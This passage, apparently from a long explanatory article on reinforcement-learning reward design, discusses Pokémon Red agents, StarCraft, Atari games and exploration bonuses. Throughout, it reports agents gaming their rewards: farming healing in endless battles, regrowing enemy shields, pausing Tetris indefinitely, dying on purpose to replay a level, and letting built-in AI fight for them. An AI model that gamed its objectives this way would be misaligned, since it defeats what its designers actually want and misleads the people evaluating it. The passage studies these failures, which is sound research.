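and taking both Pokémon out again earns

0.997 × 25 − 12 ≈ 12.93.

The two almost cancel, as the theorem requires. The best policy would still use the Center whenever healing helped, since a good player can heal without touching the computer. But an agent still in training learns from the rewards of individual steps, as on the lava grid, and a large loss makes it less likely to repeat the steps that led it into the building. If it then stops going in, it gets no more experience that could correct the mistake. Centers look much alike inside, so the network could easily generalize this avoidance from one town to the next.

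Keeping the best policy unchanged therefore does not prevent this kind of failure. The agent avoided the Center because it had learned badly from a reward that dropped for a reason unrelated to how well it was playing. This is not specification gaming in the strict sense, because the agent was not earning a high reward by avoiding the Center.

GamesRadar reports that the agent avoided Centers until Whidden changed the reward again, but does not describe the change. Several corrections would have removed the loss, but at least one could be exploited. If the reward counted only increases in the total, the agent could deposit two Pokémon without a penalty, withdraw them for 13 points and repeat this for the rest of the game. Rewarding only new highest totals within a game would prevent both the loss and the loop, because the agent would earn nothing more until the party's total passed its previous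 record.

A simpler explanation is that the agent may have had too little reason to go in, regardless of the deposit, because healing earned nothing directly under the rewards described so far. Training the same agent with the storage computer switched off would help to decide between the two explanations. The agent's return to healing after the reward changed can't settle the question unless we know what the change was. For example, the later reward function that Pleines and colleagues used rewarded healing, which could bring an agent back to the Centers whatever had kept it away.

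The level reward also led the agent to buy a Magikarp, a notoriously weak Pokémon that a man near Mt. Moon sells at a high price. Buying it immediately adds five levels to the party's total. GamesRadar reports that the agent bought it more than 10,000 times. The salesman sells only one per game, so the agent repeated the purchase across many games rather than looping within one, as the boat did. Whidden wanted levels to represent strength, but this purchase raised the total level while adding little strength. It probably did little harm, since a weak Pokémon in a spare place hardly weakens a party.

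Whidden noticed that the agent always took the same odd path from the starting town to its first wild Pokémon. That exact series of button presses guaranteed that it would catch the Pokémon with a single throw. Pleines and colleagues explain that the player's input influences the Game Boy's random number generator, so an agent that repeats the same button presses gets the same random outcomes. Speedrunners also exploit this. The agent has succeeded if the designer only wants that Pokémon caught, but it has not learned to catch Pokémon in general, because the sequence it memorised would fail from any other starting point. Pleines and colleagues suggest starting each game with a few random button presses to prevent such memorisation.

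Some of Whidden's changes addressed problems other than misplaced rewards. Early in the story, the player must carry a parcel back to the starting town, and the agent never managed to turn back and deliver it. Whidden skipped the errand by starting every game after the delivery, with Squirtle already in the party. Some of the agent's later progress also depended on luck. Brock's rock Pokémon resist most early attacks, and the agent learned to beat them only after a game in which its Squirtle had run out of every move except a water attack. Someone who saw the agent improve after a reward change could easily mistake an accident like this for an effect of the new reward.

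### Cases from StarCraft II and older games

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, built in 2019, is a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side. The agents were meant to defeat the enemy army. To guide learning, the designers rewarded the team for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents fighting the Protoss, an alien race whose shields recharge, stopped finishing off enemies they could have killed. They let the shields recover and damaged them again, because each recovery made more reward available. The designers later patched the exploit.

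The reward counted damage but subtracted nothing when the enemy's shields recovered, the same flaw as in the bicycle experiment. A potential-based reward using the enemy's remaining health and shields would have subtracted reward from the team each time either recovered.

Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without the shaping, rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the play, they found that the agents were leaving the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. The team changed the software so that leaving the area no longer handed over control. This is a counterexample to the idea that a reward closer to the final outcome is safe, because the battles were going better even though the agents had not learned to fight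 them.

Tom Murphy VII's 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* describes a program that did not use reinforcement learning but had a similar fault. The program examined a recording of a person playing a Nintendo game and picked out numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up. It then searched for button presses that would raise them further. Murphy hoped this would produce good play, and in Super Mario Bros. it did to some extent. In Tetris, the program stacked pieces carelessly, since placing a piece earns a few points wherever it lands. Just before the stack reached the top, which would have ended the game, the program paused and never resumed. Murphy reported the behaviour as a failure of the method and did not describe a fix.

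Chrabąszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter found a bug in Q*bert by accident while comparing algorithms on Atari games for *Back to Basics* (2018). They used evolution strategies, which make random changes to a network and favour the changes that raise the score. In the game, the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid to change the colour of every cube. One agent completed the first level and then hopped about in no obvious pattern. The game did not move on to the next level, the cubes began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before its time ran out.

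The Q*bert researchers were comparing algorithms by score, so they had no need to change the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole hardly matters for this purpose, because the test is whether an algorithm can find ways to score, and exploiting the bug is one way. The same agent would be a failure for someone who wanted it to play Q*bert as people do. Whether an agent is gaming its specification therefore depends on the intended objective as well as the agent's behaviour, so two researchers watching the same play could reasonably disagree.

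In Road Runner, a bird runs along a road and collects seed while a coyote chases it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, in *Trial without Error* (2017), trained an agent on the game's score, although they also wanted it to get past the first level. The agent learned to get itself killed late in that level so that it could replay it, which earned more points than playing the harder second level. Losing a life was not penalised enough to discourage this. The researchers kept the same score but had a person block the actions that led to these deaths. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking. Deaths became much rarer but did not stop.

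### The specification gaming catalogue

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues keep a public catalogue of specification gaming that includes CoastRunners, Tetris, Q*bert and Road Runner. By April 2020 they had collected about 60 examples from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. A case reaches the catalogue only if someone watches the agent closely enough to notice the behaviour, thinks it strange enough to write down, and publishes it or sends it in. The catalogue therefore includes obvious cases, like a burning boat going round in circles, but probably misses subtler ones, such as an agent that gathers gold for slightly too long before attacking.

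The catalogue cannot show how often agents game their rewards, because it includes only some of the agents that did so and does not record how many were trained in total. Its 60 cases could have come from a few hundred agents or from a hundred thousand. Growth in the list would not reveal the rate either, since more researchers might be training agents, or more of them might have heard of the list.

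Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless call these behaviours common, and Dharna and colleagues write that their own collection shows unexpected behaviour to be "commonplace in modern AI". Both may be right, since people who train agents have seen far more such cases than they write up, but collections made up only of surprising cases can't show how common the behaviours are. They do show that the faults vary widely. Those in this section alone involve reappearing targets, moving scenery, recharging shields, a pause button and a bug in an old game, and a designer who checked for one would not necessarily find the others.

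Adding up several catalogues would make the count worse, because they overlap. Krakovna's catalogue and the collection by Dharna and colleagues, which Krakovna co-wrote, both include the boat. The AI Incident Database also lists it, as *Incident 65*, and the only report it cites is OpenAI's original post. Details also change in the retelling. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it as a web game through Universe. An automatic classification in the AI Incident Database places the incident after deployment, but the boat was a research agent that was never deployed. Neither error affects the main point of the story, but both are reasons to check OpenAI's original post.

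Dharna and colleagues took more care than most over their sources. They contacted some of the researchers whose cases were already public, and marked which words came from the people involved. They mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, and chose cases that came up while researchers were working on something else. This makes the cases more natural, but it also helps to explain why so few include a comparison run. A team that wants a working agent has little reason to use more computing time on a reward it already knows is faulty, so it corrects the reward, often along with several other things.

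A proper ablation would run the faulty and the corrected reward several times each and count how often each produced the behaviour. Whidden's change of threshold comes close because he describes changing only one thing, but he does not say in his account how many times he trained either version. The Road Runner study compared agents with and without human blocking because it was designed to test the blocking. The boat example includes only the faulty reward.

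Repeated runs matter because chance can decide whether an agent finds an exploit. In the later Pokémon ablations by Pleines and colleagues, some designs led the agent to farm the healing reward in one run but not in others.

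## Pokémon Red experiments that remove one reward at a time

Pleines and colleagues trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with four shaping rewards, then removed or enlarged one reward at a time and trained again, with five runs of each version. Most case reports lack such comparisons. The experiments cover only the first fifth of the game.

### Four rewards and a growing time limit

At every step, the agent receives the sum of four rewards. It earns 2 points for each completed event, such as beating a trainer, and 0.005 points for each map position it visits for the first time in that episode. The other two rewards vary according to formulas.

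- The healing reward is 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP, where HP (hit points) is a Pokémon's health and the sum runs over the party of up to six. It applies only when health rises.
- The level reward is 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4), where L is the sum of the party's levels. The agent presumably receives the rise in this quantity, because paying all of it at every step would swamp the other rewards.

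Healing one Pokémon from almost no health to full health earns about 2.5 points, more than the event reward for beating a gym leader. The agent would have to visit 500 new positions to earn as much by exploring.

An episode ends only when the agent runs out of steps. The agent starts with 10,240 steps and gains 2,048 for every event it completes, so thirty events extend the episode to 71,680 steps. With a fixed limit, all 32 copies of the game would restart together and repeatedly fill the training data with the same early scenes, and the network might forget what it had learned about later ones. Extending the limit with each event spreads out the restarts. It also makes an event worth more than its 2-point reward, since the agent can use the extra steps to collect other rewards.

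In the baseline version, the agent starts with Squirtle after the parcel errand, which Whidden had also skipped. Pleines and colleagues tracked seven milestones: entering Viridian Forest, beating Brock, reaching Mt. Moon, reaching Cerulean City, beating its gym leader Misty, finishing a quest for the character Bill, and beating a thief in Cerulean City. They tested every run for 30 episodes at each of 25 points during training and reported the point with the best progress. Skilled human players also played through this part of the game 30 times.

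The table gives averages per episode for the main versions. The number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differed.

| Version | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty | Heals | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human players | 7.00 ± 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23 | 1,997 |
| No level reward | 4.60 ± 0.7 | 95% | 79% | 31% | 12 | 4,560 |
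| Baseline (Squirtle) | 4.19 ± 0.2 | 99% | 85% | 27% | 13 | 4,275 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 ± 0.2 | 99% | 91% | 7% | 1 | 5,637 |
| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 2.89 ± 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 1.04 ± 0.1 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| No exploration reward | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |

The baseline agent took about as many steps as the human players to beat Brock (5,587 against 5,403), but more than twice as many to reach Cerulean City (25,299 against 11,188). Part of the gap comes from text, because even a short dialogue takes at least ten steps to clear. An agent that played with fast text and no battle animations reached the city in 18,523 steps. The agents also wasted steps that people saved, for example by watching a Pokémon evolve when pressing B would have skipped about 15 steps. The reward did not penalise this waste except through discounting,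 whereas Mudireddy and Patibandla later added penalties for loops and useless button presses.

### Healing in the middle of a fight

The clearest exploit appeared when Pleines and colleagues gave the agent Bulbasaur instead of Squirtle without changing the rewards. Bulbasaur can learn Leech Seed, a move that transfers health from the opponent to Bulbasaur. In Mt. Moon, the agent met Zubats, which took health back with a similar move, Leech Life. The battles became almost endless, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur regained health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and earned another reward for healing there.

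These agents healed 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline. They reached Mt. Moon in 94 per cent of episodes but never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

The battle works like the bicycle ride in circles, because the agent is rewarded for gaining health but not penalised for losing it. If a typical heal restored a tenth of Bulbasaur's health, it would earn 0.25 points, and 399 heals would earn about 100. The agent would have to complete 50 story events to earn as much, and the baseline agent had only about 52 recorded by the end of an episode.

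The baseline agent rarely exploited this loophole, probably because Squirtle has no move that drains health. Both agents had the same reward, so a designer who tested it only with Squirtle could easily have judged it safe.

The exploit took another form near the starting town, where the player's mother heals the party for free. Some agents stayed close to home, fighting wild Pokémon and returning to her. This happened in at least one of five runs in each of three setups, in which agents started with Charmander, used a network with memory, or chose their own starter. Agents that chose their own starter beat Brock in 79 per cent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs that nearly always won and one that never did would produce those figures, so probably none of the five runs had a win rate near the average.

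Removing the healing reward stopped the farming, but it also stopped useful healing. The baseline agent visited Pokémon Centers 19 times per episode, while the agent without the reward visited them 0.04 times. It lost its whole party about as often as the baseline, between nine and ten times per episode. After such a loss, the player returns to the last Center visited, or to home in Pallet Town if it has visited none. An agent that never used a Center therefore had to walk back from Pallet Town each time. The agent without the reward took about 3,500 more steps to reach Cerulean City than the baseline, and it beat Misty in 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 27 per cent for the baseline.

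The effect of the removal depended on the starter. Pleines and colleagues write that removing the healing reward generally hurts performance and that Bulbasaur is an exception. Their own figures show Charmander improving too:

| Starter | Beat Brock, with healing reward | Beat Brock, without | Reached Cerulean City, with healing reward | Reached Cerulean City, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 99% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
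| Charmander | 69% | 94% | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 97% | 0% | 26% |
| Agent's own choice | 79% | 97% | 75% | 45% |

Removing the healing reward helped with Charmander, because the reward had led some runs to farm it near home. Squirtle runs had mostly used the reward as intended, so removing it took away its benefits later in the game, against Misty. The same reward can therefore help or harm a Pokémon agent, even in the same game with the same learning algorithm.

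Pleines and colleagues tested only removal. A designer could instead keep the healing reward and subtract reward when health falls, which is close to potential-based shaping with party health as the potential. The Zubat battles would earn almost nothing, while healing at a Center would still earn reward. However, the agent would lose reward at the start of every battle, and early in training it might learn to avoid fighting, much as Whidden's agent learned to avoid Pokémon Centers after one large loss of reward.

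### Exploration rewards that are missing or too large

Without the exploration reward, the agent visited 35 positions per episode and completed no milestones. Its Squirtle stayed at level 6, and the agent never lost a battle badly enough to be sent home. The other three rewards were still available, but the agent rarely came across any of them near its starting point.

Multiplying the exploration reward by ten caused a different failure. The agent beat Brock in 4 per cent of episodes, down from 99, because it avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. Some arithmetic shows why the size of the reward matters so much. Suppose the agent can reach one new position at every step. At γ = 0.997, this stream of rewards has a discounted value of

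0.005 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 1.7 points,

or 16.7 points with the larger reward. A trainer battle lasting 100 steps delays the whole stream and costs about 26 per cent of its value. That is 0.4 points at the original rate and 4.3 at the larger one. Winning earns 2 points, worth about 1.5 when the battle begins. The original reward therefore makes the battle worthwhile, and the larger one makes it a waste of time. A real agent runs out of new positions nearby, so these figures overstate the cost, but they show how a single multiplication can reverse the choice.

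The agent with the larger reward explored less than the baseline, visiting 3,284 positions per episode compared with 4,275. It could not reach Mt. Moon without beating Brock, and its episodes were extended only a little because it completed few events. Even the agent that stayed at home was credited with about 13 events, presumably mostly from the part of the story that every run skipped. If so, the agent with the larger reward completed only about three more, and its episodes would have lasted about 16,000 steps, while the baseline's would have lasted nearly 90,000.

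The two experiments show that an exploration reward of zero is too small and one of 0.05 is too large, but not how precisely a designer has to choose a value in between. Runs at half and double the original 0.005 would be more useful to someone designing a new reward.

### Levels, badges and a quest that required memory

The version without a level reward had the highest reported average progress of any agent, at 4.60 milestones, but this figure is inconsistent with its published completion rates. The average should equal the sum of the seven completion rates, as it does for the other versions in the first table. Here the rates add up to at most 4.31, even if every episode reached Viridian Forest. At 4.31, this version would still be ahead of the baseline but behind the agent with fast text, which averaged 4.40.

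Either way, the evidence that removing the reward helped is weak. The standard deviations were 0.7 without the level reward and 0.2 for the baseline, with five runs each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.7²/5 + 0.2²/5) ≈ 0.33.

The reported gain of 0.41 milestones is only slightly larger than that.

The experiment gives better evidence that the agent did not need a level reward to gain levels. Its strongest Pokémon reached an average level of 27.5 with or without the reward. Most events in this part of the game are trainer battles, which give plenty of experience, so the event reward already encouraged behaviour that raises levels. Pleines and colleagues suggest that removing the level reward let the agent concentrate on events. It completed more of them without that reward, 58 against 52, but the numbers varied a lot between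 runs.

Removing the level reward also shrank the average party from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6. The level reward gives 2.5 points for catching a level-5 Pokémon while the party's total level stays at or below 22, and 0.625 points above that, so the agent had a reason to catch Pokémon whether or not it used them. A small party did no obvious harm in the first fifth of the game, but it could matter later, when the player needs Pokémon that can learn particular moves to get past obstacles.

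Agents often left Cerulean City without Misty's badge. The baseline reached the city in 85 per cent of episodes but beat Misty in only 27 per cent. Her water Pokémon are hard to beat, especially for Charmander, which won in only 2 per cent of episodes. The story also lets the player go on to Vermilion City without fighting her. Beating her earned 2 points, the same as an optional event such as getting a potion from a bystander. Skipping her can therefore make sense under this reward, but the player later needs her badge to cut down the tree in front of the third gym. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need stronger rewards.

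Some failures had little to do with the reward. Bill's quest takes three simple interactions in the right order, and a player who leaves Bill's house too early has to start again. With fast text, 71 per cent of the agents visited the house but only 19 per cent finished the quest. When Pleines and colleagues used a network with memory, 49 per cent reached Cerulean City and 48 per cent finished the quest, so nearly every agent that arrived succeeded. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that the first agents may have needed memory rather than a larger reward for the quest.

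### Why the agent chose Charmander

Discounting led the agent to take Charmander when Squirtle was one action further away and Bulbasaur two. The reward formulas show how strong that incentive was. A starter Pokémon begins at level 5, so choosing one earns 2 points for the event and 2.5 for the levels. Delaying 4.5 points by one step at γ = 0.997 costs

4.5 × 0.003 = 0.0135 points.

Even if choosing Squirtle turned a certain loss to Brock into a certain win, the 2 points for winning 3,000 steps later would add only 2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024 to the value of that choice. The extra button press lowers that value by about 55 times as much.

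A larger discount factor would reverse the preference. At γ = 0.9995, one step of delay subtracts about 0.002 points, and a certain victory over Brock adds 0.45. Pleines and colleagues tried 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9995 before settling on 0.997 for all their experiments. A discount factor that gives the right incentive for one early decision may still make the rest of the game harder to learn. Pleines and colleagues suggest treating the choice of starter as one high-level action instead of a series of button presses, which would remove the difference in delay.

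Choosing Charmander probably slowed the agent more than it reduced its victories. Without the healing reward, agents with Charmander beat Brock in 94 per cent of episodes, and agents with Squirtle in 99 per cent. But agents with Charmander took 11,694 steps on average, about twice as many as those with Squirtle. In the full game, Charmander has an advantage because it can learn the move Cut and Squirtle cannot. Whether the agent chose badly therefore depends on how much of the game its designer wants it to finish.

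### What five runs can settle

Pleines and colleagues left the standard deviations off their graph of training progress because, they write, including them would have made the versions difficult to distinguish. Some effects are still too large to attribute to chance. Bulbasaur agents healed about 30 times as often as the baseline, a difference of nearly five standard errors. The effect of removing the exploration reward is even clearer, since none of those runs completed any milestone.

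The order of the best three versions (no level reward, fast text and the baseline) is unreliable, because the largest gap between any two of them is about 1.3 standard errors. Removing the healing reward reduced progress by about two standard errors for the Squirtle agents, which is suggestive at best. Reporting the best of 25 test points may also favour unstable versions, because widely varying results are more likely to include a lucky high.

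Five runs are particularly weak evidence that an exploit will not occur. If training produces an exploit in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing none in five runs is 0.8⁵, or about a third. The baseline mostly behaved well, but its training could still produce farming fairly often. The fast-text agent visited Pokémon Centers 111 times per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 134, so at least one of its runs may have been farming the healing reward even though the agent ranked near the top for progress.

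More runs would help, but they take a lot of machine time. Each run takes 36 hours to train and another 36 to test, so five runs of one version take about 15 days. Halving the standard error would take 20 runs, or 60 days. Training the version with memory took an average of 24 days per run, because Pleines and colleagues had to run it without a graphics processor.

### The agent that finished the game

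David Rubinstein, a co-author of the ablation study, also led a project to train an agent to play the whole game. In March 2025, he and his colleagues announced that they had succeeded in *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025), a post on the discussion site Hacker News. But *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, a page from the project's documentation, says the agent beats the game "with a few caveats".

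The learning algorithm was again Proximal Policy Optimization. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, the network had about 5 million parameters and a memory that reached back at most about 1,000 steps. It received much more information than the agent in the ablation study. Besides the screen, its input included the number of the current map, the items in the bag, the species and moves of its Pokémon, and more than 2,000 positions in the game's record of completed events.

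The team also changed how the copies of the game worked together. Copies in different parts of the game produced such varied data that the policy stopped improving, which held up the project for months. *The Swarm* describes a solution in which, whenever one copy completed a required objective, every copy loaded that copy's saved game and continued from there. With 288 copies, if each has a 1 per cent chance of reaching an objective, at least one will reach it about 94 per cent of the time. The drawback is that later training starts from one particular saved game, so the agent may not learn to cope with others. To limit this, the team cleared the saved games after each win and started again.

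The rewards covered far more kinds of behaviour than the four in the ablation study. Agents were rewarded for exploring, healing at Pokémon Centers, cutting down trees, finding hidden objects and reaching particular maps. Several of these rewards led to unintended behaviour, which the team found by plotting the agents' positions on a map. *Metrics and Visualization* reports that agents exploited the reward for hidden objects, mostly by gambling. When the team set the wrong weight for the tree-cutting reward, the agents settled on a route that let them repeatedly cut as many trees as possible.

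The team might want a tree-cutting reward despite this risk because none of the agents in the ablation study got past the tree in front of the third gym. To do so, an agent must obtain a Pokémon that can learn Cut, find the item that teaches it, work through the menus and use the move in the right place. Earlier parts of the game require none of this. Pleines and colleagues concluded that an agent would need an additional reward for these actions, and warned that further changes to the reward might create new exploits.

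Rubinstein's agents also tended to avoid battles. The team cleared the exploration record at intervals, so time spent fighting left less time to collect the exploration reward before the next reset. The same conflict between fighting and exploring appeared when Pleines and colleagues multiplied their exploration reward by ten. The two projects shared some people and much of their approach, so they are not fully independent evidence.

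The map rewards gave the agent extra reward in areas that mattered to the story. The designers call them their "least favorite addition". According to a reply in the Hacker News discussion, agents trained without them did not spend enough time in the Rocket Hideout, an underground base that the player has to clear. They wandered the world collecting other rewards, and with wild battles switched on they ended up in a tower fighting ghosts. A commenter objected that such rewards "smuggle" outside knowledge of the game into training. The objection is fair, since the designers had to know where the agent should go, but it concerns how much the agent worked out for itself. An agent guided in this way can still finish the game.

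The program also used scripts to handle some tasks without any decision from the agent. *The Pokémon Environment* lists those that remained when the team wrote up the project. These scripts threw away unneeded items when the bag was full, supplied unlimited money, lit dark caves and played the flute that wakes a sleeping Pokémon. They also taught and used Surf, which lets the player cross water, taught Strength, solved the boulder puzzles that require it, and blocked an exit near the end of the game. Some of them prevented dead ends. A player who runs out of money and cannot earn more, for example, cannot complete the Safari Zone, which is part of the main story. The team had already removed other scripts that raised the Pokémon's abilities to their maximum, taught and used Cut, and switched off wild battles.

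The team saw winning runs with each script removed on its own, but was still struggling to get a stable run with all of them removed. Success in the separate tests does not guarantee success in the combined one. If the agent won half the time with any one of eight scripts removed, and the effects were independent, it would win only once in 256 attempts with all eight removed. The reward ablations have a similar limitation, because Pleines and colleagues never removed two rewards at once.

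*Actually Coding the RL System* reports that the team spent more than a month adjusting the training settings after it already had a winning agent. This cut the time for a winning run with scripts from a day to seven hours. As with OpenAI Five, the agent's success does not show which rewards it needed.

Winning did not require skilful battling either. Another reply in the discussion says the agent tries options more or less at random and picks attacks that do damage, and that it would be "a stretch" to call it good at battling.

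Rubinstein and his colleagues would like to remove the map rewards, but do not know how while the agent cannot understand the game's text. Characters in the game often tell the player where to go next. A person can follow those directions without a reward for reaching the right map, and language models can read them too. According to *on getting unstuck*, Anthropic's model Claude has since beaten Pokémon Red, after more than a year of attempts with successive models and with tools such as saved screenshots.

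## Experiments with rewards for exploring

The exploration reward in Pokémon Red used map positions, which a program can read directly from the game. Many agents receive only the screen, so researchers have looked for ways to measure novelty from images. A common test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. An agent acting at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). An exploration bonus gives the agent other rewards to learn from in the meantime.

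### Counting visits and predicting the next screen

The simplest method keeps a count N(s) of the agent's visits to each state s and adds a bonus such as

b(s) = 1/√N(s),

multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The bonus shrinks but never reaches zero, and N visits to the same state earn about 2√N in total.

Counting fails when screens hardly ever repeat, because almost every screen then has a count of 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count, which also takes similar screens into account. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability ρ, based on the screens it has seen so far. The model then trains on that screen and gives it a new probability ρ′. If the model were simply counting, and the screen had appeared N̂ times among n, these would be ρ = N̂/n and ρ′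 = (N̂ + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

A familiar screen barely changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and the pseudo-count is large. Agents with this bonus explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a record at the time.

Another method rewards the agent for being surprised. A neural network f predicts what the agent will see after taking action aₜ on screen xₜ, and the bonus is the size of its error:

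bₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here φ turns a screen into a short list of numbers, which is easier to predict than every pixel. The prediction error tends to fall as the network trains on more screens from a place, so the agent earns more reward by going somewhere new.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone, with no reward from the game. Their better version scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which the network could already predict well. Burda and colleagues suggest that games are designed so that a curious player makes progress. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

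### Random network distillation

In the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a different prediction task. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor network f̂, with weights θ, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to copy the target's output. The bonus for a screen x is the remaining error:

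b(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖².

The predictor copies the target's arbitrary output well only for screens similar to those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign that the screen is new.

The table gives average final scores for agents that differed only in their bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
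| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in the first three games and little in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely finished it. The last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, each usable once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus was too small to make up for that loss, and the agent saved the keys only rarely, by chance.

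### Random screens and dangerous objects

In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested whether a television showing random channels distracts an agent rewarded for surprise. They built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Without the surprise bonus the agent never found the goal, and with it the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. Later accounts often omit thisecovery; for example, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) write in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent "learns to switch channels forever".

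Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen the problem in their games. The problem did appear in the RND experiments, where they trained some agents on next-screen prediction for comparison. In Montezuma's Revenge, such an agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary could not predict which room it would be in next.

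Savinov and colleagues found another case in three-dimensional mazes. Their comparison agent used the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a common version of the prediction-error bonus. It fired its gun until it ran out of ammunition. When there was no reward for reaching a goal, it covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no bonus. Removing the gun helped little, and the agent then tended to get stuck near walls with varied patterns.

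RND should be less vulnerable, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen. An agent watching a television would eventually stop earning a bonus if the pictures came from a fixed set, but would continue to earn it if the pictures were always unlike any before, much as Whidden's Pokémon agent did from watching moving water and flowers.

The RND agent showed a different behaviour, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor remains bad at them. They noticed the behaviour by watching the agent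 play and did not measure how often it happened or test the explanation. It may not have lowered the score, since it began after the agent had collected those rewards, but it took up time the agent could have spent looking for more.

Burda and colleagues may have encouraged this by letting the bonus return continue past the end of a game, so that dying did not cut off future bonuses. Agents trained only on the bonus found more rooms this way. The return from the game's own reward still stopped at death. Otherwise the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and started again, as the Road Runner agent did.

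### Novelty within an episode or over a lifetime

RND's predictor never resets, so a screen that becomes familiar in one episode stays familiar in the next. Savinov and colleagues instead gave the agent a memory that empties after every episode. A neural network estimates whether the agent could reach the current screen from any stored one within a few steps. If not, the agent earns a bonus and the screen goes into memory. Firing a gun or changing a channel takes only one step, so the resulting screen does not count as new. In mazes where the goal was always far away, agents with this bonus scored 24.7 on average, compared with 11.2 for ICM and 8.6 with no bonus.

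Which kind of record works better depends on whether the map changes between episodes. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two on small tasks built from NetHack. One bonus used the number of visits to a position over all of training, and the other rewarded the first visit in each episode. The agent had to cross several rooms with deadly lava walls, and the table shows its average reward.

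| Different maps in training | Lifetime count | First visit in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

When the map changes, a lifetime count still reduces the bonus for positions the agent visited on earlier maps, even though they may be unexplored on the new one.

A per-episode record has the opposite weakness. Suppose a fixed map has ten corridors, each of which takes a whole episode to walk, and only one leads to the goal. Every corridor earns the same bonus in every episode, so the agent has only a one in ten chance of settling on the right one. With a lifetime count, the bonus in each dead end runs out and the agent tries another corridor. On a similar fixed map, Henaff and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.96 with the lifetime count and 0.10 with the per-episode bonus,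 whose results varied greatly between runs.

With a lifetime record, an agent playing Pokémon Red would earn no bonus for repeating the long route to unexplored places, although the game's single map seems to suit such a record.

Later methods combine the two records. NovelD, from 2021, gives a bonus when the agent moves from a familiar state to a less familiar one, as measured by RND, but only on its first visit to the new state in that episode. Henaff and colleagues multiplied RND by a per-episode bonus and obtained the best results so far on a set of 16 NetHack-based tasks. Such comparisons need care, because tuning can matter more than the choice of method. PufferAI, a company that makes reinforcement learning software, complains on its page *PufferLib 3.0* about papers that report a 20 per cent gain when tuning alone can change results threefold.

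### Fading the bonus or taking it back

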